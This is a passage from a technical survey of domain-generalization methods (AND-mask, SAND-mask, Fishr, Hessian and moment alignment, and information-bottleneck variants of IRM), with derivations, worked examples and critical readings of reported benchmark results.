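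The third test was CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. A network learned to imitate a strong player from 1,000 game states in each of 64 levels, and the researchers tested it on 2,000 new levels. Computing a separate gradient for every level at each step was inefficient, so each batch came from one level and the mask used a running average of recent gradient signs. The researchers tried 1,024 hyperparameter settings for each method. The AND-mask's best runs had lower test losses than plain Adam's, and its lowest KL divergence from the player's choices was 0.0165. But this comparison uses the best test results from each search, so it has the same tuning problem as the early Colored MNIST results.

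### When a spurious feature has the same sign everywhere

The shortcuts in the spiral task point in different directions in different environments, whereas color in Colored MNIST helps in both training environments, only by different amounts. In the one-weight color model from the previous section, the gradients are p − 0.9 and p − 0.8, where p is the probability given to the label that matches the color. Both are negative until p reaches 0.8, so the mask lets the model rely on color almost as much as it does under pooled training, where p stops at 0.85.

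Treating each example as an environment doesn't help either. Color matches the label in 85% of the training images and shape in 75%, so their sums of signs are 70% and 50% of the maximum, and any threshold that blocks color also blocks shape. Parascandolo and colleagues argue that grass appears behind only 80% of cows while the cow is in every cow picture, but they acknowledge the risk that mislabeled pictures could make the mask discard the cow's features too.

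### Dead zones and SAND-mask

Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, point out that weights can get stuck in regions they call dead zones, where environments disagree about every weight and the masked gradient is therefore zero, even if the loss is high. Parascandolo and colleagues prove that the masked gradient becomes small at some point in training, but this is also true of a network stuck in a dead zone.

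In practice, momentum carries weights through the dead zones, because the optimizer keeps moving in the direction of earlier steps. Shahtalebi and colleagues found that the AND-mask could not solve the spiral task without momentum. Results also varied with the initial weights and got worse when they added noise to the spiral features.

Another problem is that the test ignores the size of the gradients. Suppose four environments have gradients 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5 for some weight. At τ = 0.5 the update passes, because three of the four gradients have the same sign. But the average gradient is −1.175, so the weight moves in the same direction as it would if only the fourth environment were used.

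SAND-mask, short for "smoothed AND", replaces the yes-or-no test with a multiplier:

m = max(0, tanh[(|average sign| − τ)/σ²]), where σ² = variance of the gradients / (average gradient)²

At τ = 0.4, the AND-mask would leave the update above unchanged, while SAND-mask multiplies it by about 0.03. If the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and −0.1, SAND-mask's multiplier is about 0.23, so a gradient with the opposite sign shrinks the update less when its magnitude is small.

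This deals with magnitudes but does little about dead zones. At the same threshold, SAND-mask is zero wherever the AND-mask is, and it is never larger. Shahtalebi and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold and relying on the multiplier to control the rest. On a version of the spiral task with 16 environments, they reported these accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Training-domain selection | Test-domain selection |
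| --- | --- | --- |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.3 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 89.0 |
| Pooled training | 45.8 | 94.2 |

SAND-mask did much worse than the AND-mask on the task the AND-mask was designed for. The AND-mask's own advantage was small in the right-hand column, where pooled training came within about three points of it when test data guided the choice of hyperparameters. On Colored MNIST with test-domain selection, SAND-mask reached 62.3%, compared with 58.6% for the AND-mask and 57.8% for pooled training.

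Shahtalebi and colleagues mention that masks in general are limited because they only filter the steps. The loss keeps pushing the network to fit the training data better, even after it has found the invariant features. A penalty, by contrast, is part of the objective, so its value shows how well the environments agree.

### The linear unit tests

The AND-mask also depends on the coordinates in which the data arrive. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, provide a direct way to check this. They designed three small problems, each with five invariant and five spurious features by default:

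- **Example 1** is a regression on causes and effects of the target, like the one in the IRM paper.
- **Example 2** imitates cows and camels. The animal features determine the label but are 100 times smaller than the background features, which match the animal 95% to 99% of the time.
- **Example 3** has two classes that differ slightly in the invariant features, in the same way everywhere. They differ much more in the spurious features, but in a different direction in each environment.

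Each problem also has a scrambled version that applies the same random rotation to the inputs in every environment, so each coordinate of the rotated input mixes invariant and spurious features. At test time the spurious features are shuffled among examples, so only a model that ignores them does well.

With three environments and 10,000 training steps, only the AND-mask and IRM came close to the best achievable error, and only on Example 1. Koyama and Yamaguchi trained five times longer, which matters on Example 2 because the tiny animal features need large weights. These are their classification errors with five environments:

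| Problem | Pooled training | AND-mask | IRM | IGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, scrambled | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Example 3, scrambled | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The AND-mask is the only method here that solves Example 3, but scrambling raises its error to chance. On Example 2, scrambling raises its error from 0 to 0.46, while the error of pooled training hardly changes. More environments don't help the AND-mask. With ten, its error on scrambled Example 3 is 0.51, while the other three methods have errors of 0.03 or below.

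For example, a model whose first weight is on an invariant feature and whose second is on a spurious one might have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −2) in two environments. The signs agree only on the first weight, so the mask correctly keeps only that one. Rotating the inputs counterclockwise by 45 degrees changes the gradients to (−2, 4) and (3, −1), up to a constant factor. The signs now disagree on both weights, so the mask blocks everything, even though the environments agree about the invariant feature as much as before. Rotation doesn't change the inner product of the gradients or the distance between them, so the penalties in Fish and IGA don't have this problem in a linear model.

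The original spiral task gives the mask the same advantage as the unscrambled examples do, because the spirals and the shortcuts occupy separate inputs. Pixels in a photograph don't separate an animal from its background like this.

### Gradient surgery and later masks

Even so, masking brought modest gains on some real images. Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2021) tested two rules in *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* that check whether a weight's gradients have the same sign in every environment. Agr-Sum adds up the gradients where all the signs match and sets the rest to zero, much like the AND-mask at τ = 1. Agr-Rand replaces the zeros with small random numbers so that no weight stays frozen.

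The experiments used AlexNet, already an old network at the time, and averaged 20 runs for each held-out environment. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy was 65.8% for Agr-Sum, 65.3% for Agr-Rand and 63.9% for pooled training. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it was 46.1%, 46.0% and 44.7% respectively. Neither method improved on pooled training on VLCS, where all four environments consist of photographs.

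As a control, Mansilla and colleagues ran the same rules on PACS with all the batches in a step drawn from one environment. Accuracy was lower for three of the four held-out environments, so agreement between environments seems to help beyond the general effect of dropping noisy updates. The near tie between the two rules also suggests that frozen weights did little harm here.

In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) applied a mask to a language model. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, on reasoning written by a larger model. Their method, abbreviated IGA, is unrelated to Koyama and Yamaguchi's IGA. The larger model restated each problem in terms of mathematics, medicine, law and science, and these four fields served as environments. The mask multiplies each gradient entry by exp(−τV), where V is the entry's variance across the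 fields.

Accuracy on unfamiliar problems from a reasoning benchmark was 65.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.1% after training on all four fields without a mask. A binary AND-mask raised it to 77.3% and the continuous mask to 79.4%, so most of the improvement came from the restated problems.

The effect of masking again depended on the coordinates in which the mask was applied. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model by training pairs of small matrices, with the product of each pair added to a large weight matrix. Their method masks a reconstructed gradient for the large matrix. When they masked the gradients of the small matrices instead, accuracy was 74.8%, slightly lower than with no mask.

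## Matching gradient variances and curvature

IGA, Fish and the AND-mask first average the gradients of each environment's examples, which discards information about how much those gradients vary. Fishr, proposed by Ramé and colleagues, instead compares environments by the variance of their examples' gradients.

### The variance penalty

Let gₑᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i from environment e, and let gₑ be the average over the environment's nₑ examples. The gradient variance is

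vₑ = Σᵢ (gₑᵢ − gₑ)² / (nₑ − 1),

with the squares taken entry by entry, so vₑ has one entry per weight. If v̄ is the average of these vectors over m environments, Fishr minimizes

average of Rₑ + λ · (1/m) · Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖².

Suppose three examples from one environment have gradients −1, 0 and 1 for some weight, and three from another have −3, 0 and 3. Both averages are zero, so IGA's penalty is zero, but the variances are 1 and 9.

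Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch from every environment and compute the average risk, as in pooled training.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately, but only for the network's final linear layer, the classifier.
3. Compute each environment's variance from its batch and blend it into a moving average, in which the old value has a weight γ of 0.9 to 0.99.
4. After a warm-up period without the penalty, add the penalty to the loss. Then update the whole network.

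The penalty is restricted to the classifier mainly to save memory. Storing a gradient for each weight and example would take far too much memory for a full ResNet-50, but its classifier for the seven classes of PACS has only 14,343 weights. The penalty still affects the earlier layers, because the classifier's gradients depend on the features those layers compute. Ramé and colleagues also suspect that early layers must be able to adapt to photographs and drawings in different ways. When they restricted IGA to the classifier too, its accuracy on Office-Home rose from 56.9% to 67.2%, compared with 66.4% for pooled training.

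The moving average matters most when batches are small. In the DomainBed version of Colored MNIST, it raised Fishr's accuracy in the environment with reversed colors from 34.0% to 58.9% when tuning used validation data from that environment. But it also raised V-REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 59.9%, so matching gradient variances had no clear advantage over matching risks on this dataset.

Estimates of how much time and memory Fishr adds to training differ. Ramé and colleagues report 2.7% more training time and 0.2% more memory than pooled training on PACS. Chen and colleagues, using a small vision transformer, measured 0.68 seconds per step against 0.36, and 14.1 GB of memory against 6.9. By either estimate, Fishr trains faster than Fish, whose training time grows in proportion to the number of environments.

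### Splitting inconsistency into risks and curvature

The theoretical case for Fishr starts from the inconsistency score behind the AND-mask. Ramé and colleagues change it slightly, to the largest value of |R_B(θ) − R_A(θ*)| over pairs of environments A and B and over the same regions around the final weights θ*. They split it as follows:

1. Assume that θ* minimizes the risk in every environment, and that each risk is a quadratic bowl around it with Hessian H.
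2. After a move Δ away from θ*, B's risk is R_B(θ*) + ½ΔᵀH_BΔ.
3. A's risk stays within ε as long as ½ΔᵀH_AΔ ≤ ε.
4. For small ε, the score is therefore the largest value, over pairs of environments, of

[R_B(θ*) − R_A(θ*)] + max of ½ΔᵀH_BΔ over the moves allowed in step 3.

The bracketed term is the gap in risks, which V-REx penalizes. This gap didn't appear in Parascandolo and colleagues' analysis because they assumed that both risks were zero. The other term depends on curvature. If the Hessians are diagonal, it equals ε times the largest ratio of B's curvature to A's in any direction, so it is smallest when the curvatures match.

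The assumption in step 1 is strong. On Colored MNIST, pooled training stops where the two environments' gradients cancel but aren't zero, so the analysis doesn't strictly apply to the solution that Fishr is supposed to replace.

### The bias term and squared errors

Fishr's connection to risks is easiest to derive for the classifier's bias, the constant it adds before converting its output to a probability. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, the gradient with respect to the bias is ŷ − y, where ŷ is the predicted probability of label 1 and y is the true label. The average of the squared gradient over an environment is that environment's mean squared error, so matching this average across environments is V-REx with squared error as the loss.

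For the weight on feature z_k, the gradient is (ŷ − y) · z_k, so its average square is a squared error in which examples with a large z_k count more. If the feature is either 0 or 1, only the examples that have it count. Ramé and colleagues call Fishr a "feature-adaptive version of V-REx" for this reason. (The quantity also depends on how common the feature is. If it is twice as common in one environment, the penalty is positive even when the errors are equally large.)

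These are averages of squares, while Fishr subtracts the mean gradient before squaring. The two agree when the mean gradient is zero. In the experiments the choice made little difference, but a small model shows that it can matter for individual weights. Take the earlier color model, in which p is the probability given to the label that matches the color, and add a bias, currently zero. Half the labels are 1, and the environment with 90% color agreement comes first:

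| Quantity in the two environments | Relies on color, p = 0.85 | Ignores color, p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient variance, bias | 0.0925 and 0.1625 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Gradient variance, color weight | 0.09 and 0.16 | 0.09 and 0.16 |
| Second derivative, either weight | 0.1275 and 0.1275 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The gradient variance for the color weight doesn't depend on p, so penalizing it does nothing. Only the penalty on the bias's gradient variance pushes the model to ignore color. Here Fishr works just like V-REx and has the same weakness when one environment has noisier labels than another.

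### From gradient variance to the Hessian

Fishr is also meant to match curvature without computing it. The argument that gradient variance approximates the diagonal of the Hessian has three steps:

1. The Hessian is close to the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of gradient entries over labels drawn from the model's own predictions.
2. That matrix is close to the "empirical" Fisher matrix, which uses the true labels.
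3. The diagonal of the empirical matrix holds the average squared gradients, which equal the variances when the mean gradient is zero.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the second step is "not fully justified theoretically". This step requires the model's predicted probabilities to approach the true ones. A model that relies on color can't meet this requirement in both environments if the relation between color and label differs between them.

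They checked the result on a network after pooled training on Colored MNIST. The cosine similarity between the gradient variances and the Hessian diagonal was above 0.9999 for the classifier and above 0.996 for all weights. However, cosine similarity ignores scale. In the table above, at p = 0.85, the similarity is also above 0.9999 in both environments, yet the variances are nearly 30% below the second derivatives in one environment and over 25% above them in the other. This matters because Fishr penalizes such differences in scale between environments.

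### Fishr on Colored MNIST

For the main test, Ramé and colleagues kept the IRM paper's network and hyperparameters and replaced only the penalty. Compared with pooled training, Fishr on all weights reduced every gap between the two training environments:

| Squared gap between environments | Pooled training | Fishr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient variances | 1.6 | 0.00004 |
| Risks | 0.01 | 0.000004 |
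| Hessian diagonals | 0.29 | 0.0003 |

The gaps in risks and Hessians began to close when the penalty weight jumped to its high value at step 190. This fits the theory but doesn't show that matching curvature helped. A network that ignores color uses only the digits, whose distribution is the same in both environments, so all three gaps would close whatever led it to ignore color.

These were the accuracies, in percent. The last column is an estimate for an environment where color and label are unrelated. Accuracy, like risk, is linear in the rate at which color agrees with the label, so the estimate interpolates between the accuracy at the average training rate of 85% and the accuracy at the test rate of 10%.

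| Method | Training | Test | Color unrelated to label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.3 |
| Fishr, all but the classifier | 65.6 | 73.8 | 69.4 |

The 73.8% in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks. A network that ignored color would be about equally accurate in training and at test. This one is eight points more accurate at test, where the correlation between color and label is reversed, so it must be using color in the opposite direction to the training correlation. In the estimated column, the four results are within a point of each other.

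Ramé and colleagues also removed the 25% label noise, so that shape predicted the label perfectly. Test accuracy was then 95.3% for both V-REx and classifier-only Fishr, 91.8% for pooled training and 82.2% for IRM. On the Fish paper's linear example with four binary features, Fishr reached 93% accuracy in both training and test, the same as Fish. Matching the full covariance matrix of the classifier's gradients on Colored MNIST gave 69.1%, no better than matching the variances alone.

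### Aligning Hessians directly

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, penalize differences in curvature directly. They object to relying on average gradients because these shrink toward zero as training converges. The gradients of any two environments then nearly match, so a penalty on gradient differences has little effect, even though the Hessians can still differ.

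Their theorem concerns the transfer measure between a source environment S and a target T. Take all classifiers whose risk in S is within ε of the minimum. The transfer measure is the largest amount by which any of them exceeds the minimum by more in T than in S. The proof assumes that the same classifier weights minimize both risks, and that the source risk curves upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction:

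1. A classifier within ε of the minimum source risk is at a squared distance of at most 2ε/μ from the shared minimum.
2. Both gradients are zero at the minimum, so each excess risk is about ½ΔᵀHΔ.
3. The difference between the excess risks is about ½Δᵀ(H_T − H_S)Δ, which is at most (ε/μ) · ‖H_T − H_S‖.

The published theorem squares the distance one time too many, but Chen and colleagues' later version has the correct exponent. With curvatures of 0.05 in S and 1 in T, the bound is 19ε, and a classifier at the edge of the allowed region reaches it. The gradients at the minimum are perfectly aligned in this example, so gradient alignment alone can't bound the test loss of a nearby classifier.

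But this argument depends mostly on the assumption that the environments share a minimum. If the weights that are best in training are also best at test, training to convergence already solves the problem, and the Hessian only determines how much higher the loss is if training stops before the minimum. Hemati and colleagues therefore add IGA's penalty on average gradients to bring the environments' minima together.

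They offer two ways to avoid computing whole Hessians, and apply both only to the classifier:

- **HGP**, short for Hessian gradient product, compares the vectors Hₑgₑ. Since Hₑgₑ equals ‖gₑ‖ times the gradient of ‖gₑ‖, two rounds of backpropagation are enough. It has the drawback that gₑ, and so the product, vanishes near convergence.
- **Hutchinson's method** estimates the diagonal. It draws a vector r of random signs and multiplies r by Hr, entry by entry. Entry i is the sum of rᵢrⱼHᵢⱼ over all j. Averaged over many draws, the terms with j ≠ i cancel and leave Hᵢᵢ. Hemati and colleagues use 100 draws per environment, which made training on Colored MNIST about four times slower than pooled training.

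### The missing labels

With cross-entropy loss, the Hessian of a linear classifier contains no labels. For two classes, the entry for features z_q and z_k is the average of ŷ(1 − ŷ) · z_q · z_k. Aligning Hessians thus means comparing features, weighted by how uncertain the predictions are. Hemati and colleagues note that this is close to CORAL, which matches feature covariances, and use the similarity to explain CORAL's good results.

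The same fact suggests that curvature alone should fail on Colored MNIST, where the main change is in how color relates to the label. In the small color model above, the second derivatives match exactly whether or not the model relies on color. Hemati and colleagues' own ablation, run with the IRM paper's settings, is consistent with this:

| Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
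| Average gradients only | 70.6 | 69.3 |
| HGP, Hessian term only | 78.9 | 53.3 |
| HGP, both terms | 71.0 | 69.4 |
| Hutchinson, Hessian term only | 84.9 | 9.8 |
| Hutchinson, both terms | 61.7 | 74.0 |

With only Hutchinson's Hessian term, the network's accuracies almost exactly match the color-only rule's 85% and 10%. HGP's Hessian term alone does better, probably because it multiplies the Hessian by a gradient, which depends on the labels. Hemati and colleagues attribute the failure of Hutchinson's term to a penalty weight tuned for IRM. That may contribute, but Hutchinson's term would not depend on the labels even with a better weight.

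This also casts doubt on the explanation that Fishr works by matching curvature. Gradient variances depend on the labels and Hessians don't, so in this task Fishr seems to work because its approximation to the Hessian is inaccurate.

Hemati and colleagues describe the 74.0% in the bottom row as nearly optimal, but the training accuracy is only 61.7%, so this network too uses color in reverse. The same interpolation as before gives an accuracy of about 67% where color is uninformative, lower than for V-REx and Fishr. Hemati and colleagues also tested a version in which 95% of each environment's examples came from one class. Hutchinson's method had the highest test accuracy there, 47.7%, compared with 35.5% for Fishr and 35.1% for V-REx, but all three are poor for a two-class task.

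Curvature looks more useful when the shift is in appearance. When the PACS sketches were held out, test accuracy was 77.0% with the gradient term alone, 79.4% with the Hessian term alone and 81.4% with both, but this is only one held-out environment. Over four image collections, Hutchinson's method averaged 68.5% and pooled training 66.6% when the researchers tuned by leaving out one training environment at a time. When the researchers tuned on validation data from all the training environments, both methods averaged 67.6%.

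### Moment alignment

*Moment Alignment*, the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, extends the theorem to several training environments and derivatives of any order. It assumes that the test environment is a mixture of the training environments. If all of them share a minimum, the excess risk at test is a weighted average of the excess risks in training, so the worst pair of training environments bounds the transfer measure. Expanding the risks around the shared minimum gives a sum of terms of the form

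(δ^(n/2) / n!) · ‖difference between the n-th derivatives‖, for n = 2, 3, and so on,

where δ = 2ε/μ. Keeping only n = 2 gives a bound like that of Hemati and colleagues. Without a shared minimum, the bound has two more parts. One is the n = 1 term, √δ · ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖. The other measures how unevenly the chosen weights fall short of each environment's own best weights. Matching Hessians is then not enough, and the gradients matter as well.

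These methods are also mathematically related to IRM. IGA's variance penalty is the average of ‖gₑ‖² minus ‖ḡ‖², where gₑ is the gradient for environment e and ḡ is the mean of these gradients. When pooled training has converged, ḡ is zero, so the penalty reduces to the average of ‖gₑ‖². This is the IRMv1 penalty if the derivative is taken with respect to the whole classifier instead of a single multiplier.

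The mixture assumption is a serious restriction. Chen and colleagues say it generally holds, because mixtures of enough normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result applies when the components can be chosen freely, whereas the training environments are few and fixed. In Colored MNIST, for example, the test environment is not a mixture of the two training environments. Chen and colleagues list relaxing the assumption as future work.

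Their algorithm, closed-form moment alignment (CMA), penalizes differences in both gradients and Hessians for the classifier. It replaces sampling with the exact formula for one example,

H = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ xxᵀ,

where p holds the predicted class probabilities, x holds the features, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A classifier with 14,000 weights has a Hessian with about 200 million entries. One version of CMA stores it. The other works with the two small factors and is slower. On Office-Home, with 65 classes, the fast version needed more than 75 GB of memory and the economical one less than 14 GB. On PACS, a step took 0.73 seconds with the fast version and 7.3 with Hutchinson's method.

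Chen and colleagues first tested CMA on fixed features from pretrained networks, processed so that one classifier should be optimal in every environment. These are accuracies on the worst group, in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 84.6 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| CORAL | 84.9 | 73.0 | 68.7 |
| Fishr | 86.1 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| CMA | 86.2 | 74.2 | 69.7 |

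CMA improves on pooled training by one or two points throughout, while Fishr's results vary more. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose just as the Hessian penalty fell, and Chen and colleagues take this as support for their theory. However, the gradient penalty took effect at the same step, so the curve can't separate the effects of the two penalties.

They then trained whole networks on five DomainBed datasets, with validation data from the test environment. CMA averaged 71.5%, Fishr 71.2%, pooled training 69.2% and CORAL 68.7%. Much of CMA's lead over pooled training came from Colored MNIST, where it scored 62.5% and pooled training 54.5%. On the other four datasets its lead averaged about one point. Chen and colleagues claim only that CMA matches existing methods, using a penalty that follows from the theory.

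## Adding an information bottleneck to invariance

A penalty that compares environments can't distinguish between two predictors that do equally well in all of them. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues argue that such ties are common in classification. To break them, they add an information bottleneck, here a term that favors representations with low entropy. Entropy is the average amount of information needed to record a value, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant has an entropy of 0.

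### Fully and partially informative features

Invariant features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label. Otherwise they are partially informative.

In the original Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is only partially informative about the label. The color is a copy of the noisy label, so it carries information about the label noise that the shape doesn't. Ahuja and colleagues compare this with a ten-class version in which the label is the digit itself, so the shape is fully informative. Each digit is assigned its own color. An image has its digit's color with probability 1.0 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, and a random color otherwise. At test time all colors are random.

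IRM does far better than pooled training on the original task but hardly any better on the ten-class version. This matters because Ahuja and colleagues think most human-labeled datasets resemble the ten-class version. People label a cow by looking at the cow, and they need the background only if the animal is blurred.

### Two classifiers with no training errors

A simplified example has two features, each equal to +1 or −1. The label always equals the invariant feature. The spurious feature agrees with the invariant one 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% of the time in the other. Classifier A uses the invariant feature as its score, and classifier B adds half the spurious feature. Both predict the sign of the score:

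| Invariant feature (= label) | Spurious feature | Score of A | Score of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

Neither classifier makes any errors. But if the spurious feature equals −4 in a new environment, B's score for an example with label +1 is 1 − 2 = −1, so B misclassifies it.

If risk is measured by error rate, both classifiers have zero risk in both environments, so they score the same under V-REx and group DRO. Both also satisfy IRM's condition, because no other classifier could do better in either environment. Adding more environments with other rates of agreement wouldn't help, since both classifiers would still make no errors.

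With cross-entropy loss, B's risks differ slightly, at 0.229 and 0.256. But long training tends to scale up the weights, and multiplying B's weights by ten shrinks the gap from 0.027 to 0.0007.

A and B differ in the entropy of their scores. A's score takes two values equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit. B's score takes four values, and its entropy is 1.47 bits in the first environment and 1.72 in the second. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would also have an entropy of 1 bit, but its error rates would be 10% and 20%. A therefore has the lowest entropy of the classifiers here that make no training errors.

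### When classification can generalize at all

Ahuja and colleagues prove their results for a linear model. The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the invariant features lie, and noise flips it with probability q below one half. The input is an invertible linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features.

They first show that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every new environment if there are at least two invariant features, and their training values are bounded and leave a gap on both sides of the boundary. The boundary could then tilt slightly within the gap without changing any training label. For example, if all training examples lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the rules "z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0" and "2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0" both fit. The rules disagree at (1, −1.5), and a new environment could consist entirely of such points. Linear regression doesn't have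 this problem, because the values of a linear function on a small region determine its values everywhere.

Classification therefore needs a further assumption. The one Ahuja and colleagues make is support overlap: in any new environment, the invariant features take only values that occurred in some training environment, though their frequencies can change. Two results follow if the spurious features are also bounded in training:

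- If every combination of invariant and spurious features in the new environment also occurred in training, pooled training and IRM both succeed, even if they produce a classifier like B.
- If the spurious features can leave their training range, only classifiers that ignore them are safe. Neither pooled training nor IRM rules out the others.

So in the two-feature example, B fails only when the spurious feature takes a new value. If it stays at +1 or −1, B makes no errors even when the correlation reverses completely.

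*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows that support overlap is a stronger condition than necessary. It is enough for every linear boundary that is optimal for the training environments' invariant features to remain optimal in the new environment. For instance, new examples at (2, 2) would violate support overlap but cause no errors, because every linear rule that fits (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also classifies them correctly.

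### IB-IRM and IB-ERM

IB-IRM minimizes the entropy of the model's output, summed over the training environments, under two constraints:

- The average risk must not exceed a chosen limit.
- The same classifier must be optimal in every environment, as in IRM.

IB-ERM drops the second constraint.

When the invariant features are fully informative, both methods provably succeed under support overlap, with no restriction on where the spurious features move at test time. The theorem sets the risk limit to the noise rate q. It also assumes that in training the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise W, which is bounded, has mean zero and is independent of the invariant features. The proof is by contradiction:

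1. Suppose a solution uses the spurious features. Its score is then a linear function of the invariant features plus a multiple of W.
2. Remove the part that contains W. Since W has mean zero, it sometimes pushes the score toward the wrong side. The score had the correct sign even then, so it still has the correct sign without W.
3. Removing W also lowers the entropy, because adding independent noise always raises it.
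4. The original solution therefore didn't have the lowest entropy.

The bottleneck isn't enough when the invariant features are partially informative. Suppose the label is 1 when two coin flips differ, with some noise, and a spurious feature copies the label with less noise. The coin flips take 2 bits to record, while the spurious feature takes at most 1 bit and predicts better. Training with only a bottleneck would favor the spurious feature, but the invariance constraint excludes it if its reliability varies between environments. For linear regression with partially informative features, IRM and IB-IRM succeed if there are more than twice as many environments as input dimensions and the environments differ enough, while pooled training and IB-ERM fail. IB-IRM is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both cases.

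### Variance in place of entropy

Entropy is hard to minimize directly, so the practical objective penalizes the variance of the representation Φ:

Σₑ [Rₑ + λ · (IRMv1 penalty in e) + γ · Var(Φ)]

Setting λ = 0 gives IB-ERM. Penalizing the variance is justified because a normal variable has the highest entropy among continuous variables with the same variance, so lowering the variance lowers an upper limit on the entropy.

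In the two-feature example, the variance penalty removes the spurious feature completely. Let a be the size of the score when the features agree, which happens with probability p on average, and let b be its size when they disagree. With exponential loss, the IB-ERM objective is

p · (e⁻ᵃ + γa²) + (1 − p) · (e⁻ᵇ + γb²).

Both brackets contain the same function, so the same value minimizes both, and a = b. The spurious feature's weight, (a − b)/2, is therefore zero.

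Pooled training also reaches this solution, but very slowly. Without the variance term, a and b grow forever, and a stays larger because the features agree more often than they disagree. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant one shrinks logarithmically. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that, with 90% agreement and γ = 0.58, when IB-ERM's ratio has fallen to 0.001, pooled training's is still at least 0.09.

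IB-IRM also inherits the weaknesses of the IRMv1 penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that a representation built on spurious features can satisfy a slightly relaxed version of IRMv1's condition if the training environments are very similar and those features predict well.

### What each term adds

Ahuja and colleagues ran the linear unit tests with 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose between them using training environments only. These are the classification errors from 2021:

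| Problem | Pooled training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example 2, 3 environments | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 scrambled, 3 environments | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Example 2, 6 environments | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Example 2 scrambled, 6 environments | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Example 3, 6 environments | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In Example 2, the cow-and-camel problem, the invariant features are fully informative, and all of the improvement comes from the bottleneck. The bottleneck also works on the scrambled version, where the AND-mask fails. In Example 3, the invariant features are partially informative, and the invariance term helps more. With only three environments, all four methods have errors near 0.5 on Example 3.

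IB-IRM's error of 0.43 on Example 2 with six environments is inconsistent with calling it the safe choice. The theorem describes the exact solution of the constrained problem, but in practice the user has to choose two penalty weights without seeing shifted data.

The gain on Example 2 may also come largely from faster training. Pooled training nearly solved both versions when Koyama and Yamaguchi ran it for longer, which fits the calculation above.

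The image results, in percent accuracy, show a similar split between the two terms:

| Dataset | Pooled training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Camera traps, one held-out location | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO objects on colored backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

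On the ten-class task, the bottleneck adds 11.5 points of accuracy and the invariance term adds about one. Using both does no better than using the bottleneck alone. A network trained on images whose colors were unrelated to the digits reached 99.0%, so the bottleneck closes less than a third of the gap to that network.

This task doesn't meet the conditions under which pooled training must fail, either. In the second training environment, 10% of the images have random colors, so every combination of digit and color occurs in training. With unlimited data, pooled training should therefore succeed. The bottleneck seems to help here because each mismatched combination appears in only about 20 images.

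On the original task, the invariance term raises accuracy by 50 points, and adding the bottleneck raises it by less than one more. IB-ERM's 50.2% is what guessing would give, so its bottleneck has probably removed information about shape as well as color. These figures depend on tuning with data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. On the ten-class task, the two ways of tuning gave almost the same results.

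### The invariant information bottleneck

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, replace both of IB-IRM's penalties with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With representation Z, label Y, input X and environment D, their method (IIB) maximizes

I(Z; Y) − λ · I(Y; D | Z) − β · I(X; Z).

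The first term rewards predicting the label, and the last term is the bottleneck. The term I(Y; D | Z), the conditional mutual information between label and environment, measures how much knowing the environment still helps to predict the label once Z is known. It is zero if the relation between Z and the label is the same in every environment.

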